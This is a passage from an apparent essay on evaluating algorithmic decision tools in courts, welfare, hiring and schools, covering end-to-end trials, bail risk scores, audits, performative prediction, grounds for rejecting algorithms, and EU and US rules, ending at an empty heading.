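A benchmark like the one with Nora ends when the agent sends its message. It doesn't cover whether the user reads the draft first, or whether Nora passes the message on. The usual test of a risk score also ends early, once the developer has compared the score's predictions with the recorded outcomes of past cases.

An end-to-end evaluation tests the outcomes of the whole decision process, including what people do with the model's output. For a bail court, that means comparing how many people go to jail or miss a hearing when the court uses the score and when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts suggested little or no benefit to students.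 In another case, researchers gave a random group of employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and found that the caseworkers largely ignored it, which an accuracy test could not have revealed.

Testing a model on past cases can also give a wrong measure of its accuracy, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can record. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases the 60 who seem most reliable, and 12 of them miss court. Of the 40 kept in jail, 20 would have missed court if released. The true rate for all 100 is therefore 32%, but a model that predicts 20% will look perfect, because the records contain outcomes only for the 60 who were released.

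A risk score also predicts only what happens if the court doesn't intervene. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this prediction doesn't identify the people whose behaviour cash bail would change. An accurate score would be the same for two defendants who each have a 40% risk of a new arrest, even though bail might prevent an arrest in one case and make one more likely in the other, perhaps because the defendant loses a job while in jail.

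### Ways to test the whole process

| Design | What the institution does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Runs the model on live cases but shows nobody the output | Staff can't react to it |
| Staged pilot | Introduces the model in some offices before others | The first offices may differ from the rest |
| Cut-off comparison | Compares people just above and just below a score threshold | Covers only people near the threshold |
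| Randomised introduction | Shows staff the output in a random share of cases | Needs many cases, and staff may carry habits over |
| Field observation | Lets researchers watch and question the staff | Can't measure the effect on outcomes |

Silent running is an easy precaution that measures accuracy on current local cases and can expose faulty data before anyone relies on them. Similarly, the Dane County clerk's office calculated the PSA even in cases where the commissioner got no printout, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). These hidden scores gave the researchers a baseline for how often the commissioner would agree with the recommendation without seeing it.

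A staged pilot tests a model together with the staff who use it, as Amsterdam did with a model for screening welfare claims. Missed hearings might fall from 20% to 15% in a court that adopts a score, and from 20% to 17% in a neighbouring court that doesn't. Subtracting the second change from the first attributes a drop of 2 percentage points to the score instead of 5. This is right only if the two courts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the first court also began sending reminders that year, the estimate includes their effect too.

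Randomisation makes such coincidences unlikely, but a judge who sees the score in some cases may start to think differently about the others. Suppose a judge would release 60% of defendants without the score and 70% with it, but learns from the scores and starts releasing 65% even in cases without one. The trial will then show an effect of 5 points instead of the true 10. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses Dane County's data to simulate several judges and examine how a trial's design changes the measured effect on their decisions. Giving the score to some judges and withholding it from others would avoid the problem, but few courts have enough judges for that.

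Trials also need many cases. Researchers need about 6,000 defendants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed hearings from 20% to 18% at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison of 1,891 Dane County decisions could therefore easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

### The same score in Wisconsin and Utah

Imai and colleagues ran a similar trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. The raw figures from Utah look very different from those for Dane County, which come from the interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed.

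| Released without cash bail | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, Wisconsin | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Four Utah counties | 18.3% | 23.6% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the rise in Utah, which had nearly 5,000 cases on each side of the comparison. The score used the same nine facts in both states, but the institutions around it differed. Utah's judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or any input from a defence lawyer, and were usually harsher than the recommendation. In Dane County, the commissioner was usually more lenient than the recommendation. Each place also had its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. No one could have predicted from a test of the PSA's accuracy that using it would leave the overall release rate unchanged in Dane County and raise the rate by 5 points in Utah.

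Whether Utah's change was an improvement depends partly on how harmful one considers cash bail itself, compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues found that the more harmful cash bail is considered, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges did better with the PSA. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues used a simpler standard, the share of defendants the commissioner misclassified, and found no significant improvement with the printout. Automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have done worse than the commissioner, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

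### A recruitment service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the Barcelona city council's development agency, uses TalentClue, search software supplied by another company, to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

The audit divides recruitment into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters, which can include sex and age, and uses them to search TalentClue. The search returns a list of profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist from it. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. Nobody records which keywords and filters the analyst used or which candidates the search left out, and the agency doesn't systematically learn what happens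 after it hands over the shortlist, so for several stages Galdón-Clavell could describe how bias might enter but could not measure it.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The difference was not statistically significant, but the stages in between look less equal.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average minimum salary of the vacancies matched to them | €16,492 | €17,639 |
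| Shortlisted for jobs under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Shortlisted for jobs at €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Shortlisted for jobs over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Shortlisted for part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Shortlisted for full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Shortlisted at age 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The salary gap at the matching stage persisted within 15 of 20 sectors, so it doesn't come only from women looking for work in badly paid sectors. Between matching and shortlisting, women's share of candidates fell from 27.0% to 14.6% in real estate and architecture but rose by 4.9 points in healthcare. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist in 3.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for men, but there were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. People aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although they are 15.6% of the city's labour force. The service may exclude them, or someone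 may have cut them from the dataset.

Totals can be equal despite gaps like these. If ten men and five women get the well-paid jobs, and five men and ten women get the badly paid ones, each group gets 15 jobs in total.

According to Galdón-Clavell, an audit of the model's output would have found the near-equal totals and missed the gaps. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the share of women among those hired is already an end-to-end result, which depends on the choices of analysts and employers as well as on the software. The vendor never gave access to TalentClue's ranking method, and testing the method itself might have revealed serious bias or none. The audit does show that an end-to-end evaluation can fail in the same way as a model test if it reports only one number.

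The causes also remain unknown. The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records lack gender. The gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented attempt to reduce it, while the overall shortlisting rate fell by half. An auditor in 2017 would have reached a different verdict from one in 2022.

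### Problems that appear only in use

Someone has to watch an analyst work to find out why the analyst passes over a candidate. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reports this kind of observation at a social welfare organisation in England that was introducing a machine-learning tool to help prevent falls among older adults. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the researchers spent more than 100 hours observing and held 53 interviews with data scientists, project managers, consultants and administrators.

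People there wanted to know what to do for someone with a high score, so they tried to work out which services to recommend from the inputs that had contributed most to it. But the developers had chosen the inputs because they predicted falls, and these turned out to be things that services couldn't change. If a high score comes mostly from a person's age, for instance, that gives no reason to recommend any particular service. And even if using a walking frame predicts falls, taking the frame away would be dangerous. The predictions could be perfectly accurate and still not help people decide what to do.

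Reinmund and colleagues then reviewed 22 studies that had followed similar tools over time, held five workshops with 15 practitioners, and identified 11 kinds of problem. Some concern data. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while introducing a warning system, so the readings no longer matched the model's expected inputs. In an evaluation of diabetic eye screening, staff took photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough. Other problems concern the work. In one study, doctors rarely saw the medical histories a tool had generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print them. In child welfare, caseworkers wanted to know about immediate danger, but the tool predicted whether a family would be referred again in the long run.

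These problems arise under different conditions. The mismatch in child welfare is typical of projects in which managers far from the daily work set the prediction target early, often with long-term costs in mind. The confusion over causes arises when people look for advice in statistics that developers chose only for predictive power. Other problems begin with the staff, who adapt any tool to their own routines and may set a score aside because they notice something about the patient that the model has no data on. Reinmund and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that these problems come only from designers' poor understanding of social life.

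Silent running would probably have caught the changed blood test, but it would not have caught the unprinted histories, because nobody is supposed to receive the output during a silent run. Field observation also has gaps. The study doesn't establish how common each problem is, and its interviews at the organisation were with people who built or ran the programme, not the older adults it served.

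### How judges used risk scores over time

Courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study what happened after the first few months. Virginia introduced them at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the threshold for a lenient recommendation with people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the recommendations, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

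The scores did not deliver the expected benefits. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for those with low ones, but the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In an earlier simulation of pretrial detention, other researchers had estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. They assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions, whereas in Virginia the judges kept the final say.

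Judges departed from the recommendations mainly to protect young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. After the risk scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret such systematic departures as a sign that judges had objectives besides preventing crime.

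The judges also seemed to use the scores less as the years passed. A pilot in the first year would have overestimated their influence.

Kentucky had a similar experience after it made risk assessment mandatory. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, it would have risen by 37 points.

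Judges also differ greatly from one another. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet reoffending was no higher. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. This result is much more hopeful than Virginia's, though it compares judges with one another rather than courts before and after they got a score.

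Pretrial officers, who administer risk assessments, may depart from the recommendation before a judge does. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) describes their personal, professional and organisational reasons for overriding the assessments. An evaluation that only compares scores with judges' decisions could miss these overrides.

### When a prediction changes the data

A tool can change the institution it enters, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect, and a formula can express part of that change. An ordinary model test assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. In performative prediction, deploying a model with parameters θ changes the distribution to D(θ). Let ℓ(z; θ) be the penalty for the model's error on a case z. A stable point θ* is a model that is still the best choice for the data its own use produces:

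θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ*)

"Argmin" means the value of θ that minimizes the average penalty E[ℓ]. At a stable point, retraining the model on the new data produces the same model.

Suppose a court uses a model to predict θ, the share of defendants with an earlier absence who will miss their next hearing. In the old records, that share is 50%. Staff phone more of these defendants when the prediction is higher, so the share who miss court becomes 0.5 − 0.4θ. The developer first deploys a prediction of 50%, so staff make a lot of calls and only 30% miss court. The developer then retrains the model on these new records and deploys a prediction of 30%. Staff make fewer calls, and absences rise to 38%.

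| | Prediction | Share who then miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Round 2 | 30% | 38% |
| Stable point | 35.7% | 35.7% |

Further rounds of retraining bring the prediction closer to the stable point, where 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.357. This happens because the staff prevent only 0.4 points of absences for each extra point of predicted risk. If they prevented more than one point, each retraining would push the prediction further from the stable point.

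The least accurate prediction in the table led to the best outcome. It was wrong by 20 points because it alarmed the staff, who then made the calls that brought people to court. Someone who checked only the model's accuracy after deployment would conclude that it had failed and replace it with one that leads to more absences.

In the formula, the data depend only on the model. But judges in Kentucky responded differently to the same scores once the legislature recommended leniency, and judges in Virginia lost interest over time. A modeller can account for these changes by adding the law and the date as variables. A change in what a court may do with a prediction, such as Wisconsin's new bail law, is harder to account for because every number in D(θ) can stay the same. Similarly, if defendants come to feel that a machine has judged them, the formula reflects this only if they behave differently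 as a result.

### Whether end-to-end tests are worth the trouble

The Dane County trial took about seven years from its first case to its final results. Developers of language models release new versions within months, so a trial that long would evaluate a product its users had long since replaced. The results may also not apply elsewhere, as the comparison with Utah shows.

The delay is a serious problem, but institutions can often get a useful answer sooner by measuring decisions, which change before outcomes do and often by more. To detect an effect on release as large as the one in Utah, a court would need just over 900 defendants in each group, instead of the 6,000 needed to detect a small change in attendance. If the printout has no effect on judges' decisions, there is little point in waiting two years to see whether it reduced crime.

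Model tests are at least as open as trials to the objection that their results are specific to one site. If a court can't rely on a trial from another state, it has even less reason to rely on an accuracy figure that leaves out the judges. Such a court has reason to run a small trial of its own, or at least to count releases and missed hearings before buying a model.

Liu and colleagues note that experimenting with certain interventions may be unethical, and that trials need rules for stopping early. They also warn that people may pay more attention to a tool when they know researchers are evaluating it, which makes the results look better than they would in ordinary use.

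Model tests remain the best way to rule out bad tools. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of patients with the condition in one outside evaluation, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could discover this from its own records before nurses had to respond to any alerts. Liu and colleagues allow that even a weak predictor might improve outcomes by making staff more consistent, but a hospital could probably get that benefit from a checklist.

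Model tests can also compare two products on the same cases, check whether errors fall more heavily on one group, and detect a drop in accuracy after a software update. If a test shows that a new version of a score gives the same recommendation as the old one in 99 cases out of 100, the results of a trial of the old version probably still apply, as long as the staff, the law and the kinds of cases haven't changed much.

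## Grounds for judging an algorithm unsuitable

A hospital has an obvious reason to stop using a sepsis model if it finds that the model misses two in three patients with sepsis. There can also be reasons to reject an algorithm before anyone has built a model to test. Selbst and colleagues think computer scientists tend to overlook these reasons because they start from the tool. A team can keep expanding its model to include more of the surroundings without asking whether it should build the model at all. Selbst and colleagues call this the solutionism trap, the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology.

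### Disputed values and unmanageable complexity

Selbst and colleagues describe two situations in which modelling won't work however much detail designers add. In the first, people disagree about what is fair, or their views are changing, but a model needs one fixed definition. In the second, the setting is so complex that a proper model would need an impossible amount of information. For a bail score, Selbst and colleagues would want to know whether judges are elected and follow political shifts, whether missing court is in practice a sign of poverty, and how the local population may soon change.

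Taken literally, the first condition would also rule out written law. Bail statutes and income limits for tax credits fix definitions that people dispute. People don't expect legislatures to wait until the disagreement ends, because much of a legislature's job is to settle such questions for the time being.

Selbst and colleagues' answer to this changes the condition. They object to designers who take a side without a transparent process. A legislature debates in public, and voters can replace it. Judges can interpret a word like "reasonable" in a case that nobody foresaw, and a higher court can correct them. The threshold in a vendor's software usually has none of these protections. The condition therefore seems right if it is narrowed so that a dispute counts against an algorithm only when the code settles it and the people affected can't reopen it. Avola, the Dutch benefits software, passes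 this test fairly easily because it applies published rules, even though people disagree about welfare as much as about bail. A court could fix a risk score that fails the test by having a public body set the threshold and review it every year.

The second condition is too strong if it concerns prediction alone. In settings that nobody can model fully, formulas with a few inputs often predict at least as well as experts, who face the same complexity. The condition is more convincing when it concerns a tool's effects. Past cases can show whether a score predicts absences, but not how prosecutors, judges and defendants will behave once the score exists. Selbst and colleagues advise studying what might happen before introducing the technology where the stakes are high. They recommend "heavy resistance" only when a system depends on things that nobody can measure. Complexity is therefore more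 often a reason to run a careful pilot than to reject the system.

### Whether the label measures what the decision is about

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that needs only a description of the decision and a list of the available data. The test requires a model to be valid, to fit the values of the people concerned, and to stay reliable as conditions change. Validity comes first because a model's fairness is very hard to judge if the model predicts something other than what its makers think it predicts.

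The central part of the test is construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Coston and colleagues ask the team to imagine an oracle that can answer any question about the future. The team writes down the question it would ask and compares it with the outcomes in its records.

Their example is a child welfare hotline, where a call worker hears a report about a family and decides whether to send an investigator. The question for the oracle would be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records contain two substitutes. One is whether somebody reports the family again within, say, six months. The agency can observe this for every family, but people sometimes report families where nothing is wrong and fail to report a child who is suffering. They are also more likely to report poor families and families of colour,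 whatever the real risk. The other is whether the agency removes the child from home within two years, which it observes only for families it has investigated.

An investigation can also change the outcome. Suppose the agency investigates 100 families with serious problems, and support from social services prevents most of the harm, but 20 children are still harmed. It does not investigate another 100 families with milder problems, and 25 children are harmed. A model trained on these records would rate the families with serious problems as safer and advise the call worker not to investigate them. Statistical methods can correct this if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but notes from a phone call are unlikely to be that complete.

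Coston and colleagues look for two further mismatches. First, the inputs may have no plausible connection with the outcome, as when developers try to predict criminality from photographs of faces. Second, the people in the data may differ from the people the model will be used on. One cause is selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for some people. Selective labels can also hide unfairness, because error rates can look more equal between groups among approved borrowers than they are among all loan applicants.

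Further evidence can sometimes justify using an imperfect label. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses for its hotline, predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Its developers found that the score also identified children at higher risk of going to hospital with an injury. This is a good reason to think the score reflects real danger, although a second measure can share the faults of the first.

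The test's main weakness is that it has no pass mark. Coston and colleagues accept that a perfect match is generally impossible and that what matters is the size of the mismatch. They want to start a discussion, and they criticise ethics checklists for treating deployment as the default once a team has ticked every box. But a team could also answer all of their questions honestly, admit that the label is poor, and carry on. It would help to decide in advance which answer would end the project. The hotline's team, for example, might agree to stop if repeat reports depended more on a family's neighbourhood than on what investigators found.

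### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole class of systems. In predictive optimization, an institution uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. The term covers a college that admits the applicants with the best predicted grades, but not one that admits everyone above a certain test score or one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

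Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age. It gives a licence to anyone who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as unlikely to have an accident. Wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so some families move to richer areas to improve their children's chances. The developers trained the model on speeding violations because accidents were too rare, so it prevents fewer accidents than the state expected. Teenagers who are refused a licence can appeal, but nobody can tell them why they were refused. Wang and colleagues think most real applications are no better and seem acceptable only because people are used to them.

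Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and examined eight that severely affect people's lives or are widely used. They attribute seven recurring flaws to these eight.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, so extra teaching won't help |
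| The label differs from what people care about | A health programme predicted patients' costs in place of their needs, although some patients have less access to care |
| The training data differ from the place of use | In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
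| Technical fixes can't remove the differences between groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give both the same rate of false alarms |
| People can't contest the result effectively | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect theirs |

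Because these flaws are common and hard to fix, Wang and colleagues consider any such system illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids them. They offer 27 questions for checking this. They demand more of a system when the government runs it, when the consequences are severe, when people have no alternative, and when it imposes a burden such as detention instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency's system for predicting who will want a holiday also fits the definition, but few people need protection from the resulting advertisements.

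The evidence is uneven. Wang and colleagues consider seven flaws in eight applications, and of the 56 combinations, they classify the evidence as concrete in 22 and partial or circumstantial in 34. They blame much of this on companies that publish little, which is plausible. Still, the case is much stronger against COMPAS and the Allegheny tool than against the life insurance score, for which the evidence is partial on all seven flaws. The abstract of their 2024 version is also a little milder, saying that predictive optimization fails on its own terms but no longer calling it presumptively illegitimate.

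Wang and colleagues judge a system on "its own terms", requiring it to be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers promised, because the public accepted it on that basis. A defender can object that these terms are the developers' advertising. Holding a company to its promises is reasonable, but a tool that breaks them may still be better than whatever it replaced. Several of the flaws also shrink if a court uses a short published formula, checks it on local cases and hears appeals. Wang and colleagues accept such changes, and point out that each one makes the system less like the kind they criticise and reduces the promised savings. Their rule on the burden of proof seems sound for decisions that a state imposes on people. The claim that nobody can engineer the flaws away seems right for some of them, such as the conflict between measures of fairness, but too pessimistic about the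 right to contest a score.

### When more capacity does more good than better prediction

Even a valid and fair tool can be a poor use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study agencies that want to find the neediest people in order to help them. Let β be the share of the population that the agency wants to find, such as the 15% who will be unemployed longest, and α the share it has the staff to screen. The value V of the system is the proportion of the neediest people whom it screens. An agency can raise V by screening more people or by improving its predictions, and the prediction-access ratio compares the two:

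PAR = (gain in V from more screening) / (gain in V from better prediction)

Suppose an agency could either screen another 10% of the population, which would find 20 more people in need, or buy a better model, which would find 10 more. The ratio of these gains is 2, so the agency should expand its screening unless the expansion costs more than twice as much as the model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues calculated this ratio for a simple case in which outcomes and errors follow bell curves. They measured the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. A small increase in α does at least as much good as an equal increase in R² if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can't screen more people than the target group contains. Better prediction is most valuable when the agency can predict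 almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough staff.

They then tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted the length of unemployment with an R² of 0.15, which is typical for social outcomes. About 15% of the spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. For 1,000 new jobseekers, of whom 150 will be out of work that long, the results come to roughly this:

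| Jobseekers screened | Long-term unemployed people found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 42 |
| 250 | 84 |
| 400 | 113 |

Picking 100 people at random would find only 15, so the model is clearly useful. But an agency with 100 places would miss at least 50 people even with perfect predictions. Replacing the model with a much simpler decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the share found by only 1% to 8%. An agency might reasonably choose the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers.

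This argument applies only where unnecessary screening does no harm, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume. An offer of job counselling is harmless to someone who would have found work anyway, but a court that expanded its jail would detain many people who were going to appear, along with more of those who were going to miss their hearings. V also counts the people an agency finds, whether or not it helps them. And equal increases in α and R² may differ greatly in cost, since caseworkers are paid every year while part of a model's cost is paid only once. The calculation is therefore better for limiting what an agency spends on a model than for ruling the model out, and in most cases it supports having some prediction, as long as it's cheap.

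### Whether the institution is ready for it

Adding staff does not help if nobody has the authority to act on the results. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) proposes Institutional Alignment Readiness, a five-dimension review of the institution that would receive a particular system.

| Dimension | What the reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Institutional and operational compatibility | Can somebody approve or stop the system, and does it fit the staff's routines and calendar? |
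| Data ecosystem maturity | Can the institution collect and share data that represent the people it serves? |
| Human oversight capacity | Are there qualified people to check the results, overrule them and act on them? |
| Fiscal sustainability | Is there money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot? |
| Regulatory alignment readiness | Has the institution settled consent, privacy and appeals? |

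The reviewers decide whether the project is a no-go, suitable only for a pilot, or ready for broader deployment. They don't add up a score to reach this decision. Some gaps, such as doubt about whether the institution may legally share the data, block a project. Others, such as a shortage of trained operators, limit its scope, and a few need only monitoring.

Legara and colleagues work at the AI research centre of the Philippine education department and base the framework on two anonymised projects in a large public school system. One estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs so that staff can refer children who may need attention. The team visited a school and had an early model within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six more months because the team had to negotiate approval and access site by site. About a dozen schools have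 used the system. Wider use depends on more representative data, somewhere to refer the children, and legal conditions for sharing their health information.

The other project analyses recordings of children speaking and reading aloud for signs that they may have trouble learning. It began as a different project, which the team had to give up because the data it needed didn't exist. The current project is in a limited pilot.

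Every gap on the list has a remedy, but an institution could close them all and still have a bad tool, because none of the five dimensions covers whether the tool measures the right thing or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Legara and colleagues offer the framework as an addition to tests of the model, which partly answers this objection. However, they derived the five dimensions from the same two projects they use to illustrate them, and neither project has reached full scale, so there is no evidence yet that institutions that close the gaps do better. They also leave out public trust because a project team can't readily act on it. That seems a mistake for a tool that records children, since parents who distrust it could end the project by refusing.

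### Whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk remains even when the model is good and the institution is ready. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) ask when people should tolerate it. Their method is for autonomous robots that keep learning, and they leave open whether it suits other systems, but one stage, context alignment, carries over quite easily. The developers first document what the system can and can't do. A group of people who know the setting, such as practitioners, regulators and social scientists, then lists the ways the system might not fit its role or surroundings. For each one, the group decides whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only if reduced further.

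An acceptable risk has to be limited, justified and open to reassessment. Van Lier and colleagues compare this to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, but low platforms and soft ground can limit the harm. Probability alone doesn't settle whether a risk is limited, because a rare accident may be irreversible and a common one easy to put right. To justify the risk, the designer has to consider who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get compensation. Most people putting up with a risk doesn't justify it, since they may lack information or a realistic alternative. The judgement must stay open because conditions change. Hotter summers, for instance, have led to children burning themselves on playground equipment.

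An institution can sometimes reduce a risk by rearranging the setting around the system. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only if the system is the preferred option for a valuable job. They think that if people do the job better, the developers should improve the system before anyone asks the staff to adapt.

Their method doesn't determine how much risk is too much, so two groups with the same list could reach opposite verdicts. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act likewise requires the provider of a high-risk system to judge the remaining risk acceptable, without defining "acceptable". This gap may be unavoidable, because acceptability is partly a matter of values. But it means the verdict depends heavily on who is in the group, and van Lier and colleagues don't say who would be responsible for overseeing the process.

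### What the law forbids

A legal ban removes this discretion. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices whatever precautions a company takes. The original list, which has applied since February 2025, includes social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons, and predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. Because of the word "solely", a score that supports a judge's own assessment of facts about a crime may escape this last ban.

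In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the amendment prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS says both bans apply from 2 December 2026.

The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act permits under conditions such as risk management. These rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 (Heuking, 2026), but the new deadlines are in 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For stand-alone systems in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, the date is now December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the Act doesn't require providers of these systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

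The United States has no comparable list of bans for federal agencies, but it requires them to stop using "high-impact" AI if they can't adequately reduce its risks. This requirement is in Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. According to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a system is high-impact if an agency relies on its output as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025) gives access to education, housing and credit as examples. An agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it and provide human oversight. It must also have a plan to discontinue the system if it isn't performing properly, until it complies.

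Agencies had until April 2026, 365 days, to document their compliance. They can grant waivers but must disclose them, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. FedScoop reports that the Department of Labor said it had no active high-risk uses that broke the rules. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that, without such measures, some of the riskiest federal tools have no real oversight.

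The advantage of a ban is that a favourable risk assessment cannot override it. But bans also block some good uses, so legislatures keep them narrow, and most of the systems that worry critics are therefore legal. The American memorandum binds federal agencies but not county courts or school districts, so it does not protect a defendant with a high PSA score. A project that breaks the law has to stop, but a lawful one may still be unsuitable on any of the other grounds.

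### A speech-screening tool in a school system

The project that analyses children's speech is a good test of these grounds because its purpose is hard to object to. The system is meant to support a referral, not make a diagnosis. The table applies each ground to the project in order. Some of the verdicts depend on how the school system designs and uses the tool.

| Ground | Question about the tool | Effect |
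|---|---|---|
| Disputed value | Who decides what counts as a learning risk? | Limits it: a score may prompt a reading check but not decide a child's class |
| Complexity | How will teachers treat a child with a high score? | Limits it to a pilot until somebody has observed this |
| Validity | Does the score reflect trouble with learning, or a child's accent? | Blocks it until the team has tested this |
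| Seven flaws | Do referred children do better, and can parents challenge a score? | Limits it: no wider use without evidence and a way to appeal |
| Capacity | Can specialists see the children it flags? | Limits spending on the model, and blocks use if there are no specialists |
| Readiness | Are consent, data sharing and training in place? | Missing consent blocks it; too few trained operators limit it |
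| Remaining risk | What happens to children it misses or wrongly flags? | Limits it: teachers keep referring children, and few people see the scores |
| Law | Does it do anything the law prohibits? | Blocks it if so; in the EU, inferring pupils' emotions from their voices would be illegal |

Validity is the most serious of these grounds. Suppose a school uses a tool to predict which children will struggle to read in two years without extra help. The tool flags a girl who reads aloud slowly in the school's language, but she speaks another language at home, reads well in it, and will soon catch up. It passes a boy in the same class who speaks fluently but barely understands the text. If such cases are common, the tool sends specialists to the wrong children, and training staff will not fix the problem.

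Legara and colleagues report that internal reviewers required the team to compare the tool with existing screening practice before any broader deployment. This is sensible, but the existing screening might also mistake an accent for a difficulty, so the two could agree because they make the same mistake. It would be better to follow a sample of children, including some the tool didn't flag, and test their reading comprehension a year or two later. If the scores turned out to depend mainly on the children's home language, the school system should drop the tool.

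The reviewers also required formal referral pathways, which matter because identifying pupils who need help does not ensure that they get it. If 150 of 1,000 pupils need help and the specialists have time for 50, even a perfect tool leaves 100 without help. The school system would do better to hire specialists before paying for a more accurate model. If there were no specialists, a high score would label a child without leading to any help.

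Their other conditions mostly concern the remaining risk. They wanted restrictions on who could see the scores, protocols against stigmatising labels, limits on how long the school system keeps the data, and plans for continuing when the leadership changes. With these in place, a wrongly flagged child might lose only half an hour to an unnecessary reading check. A child the tool misses could lose much more if teachers took a low score as proof that nothing was wrong, so teachers should be able to refer children regardless of the score. The project's current stage, a limited pilot, is therefore about right, provided that the team checks for the problem with accents during the pilot and is prepared to stop.

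### What refusal leaves in place

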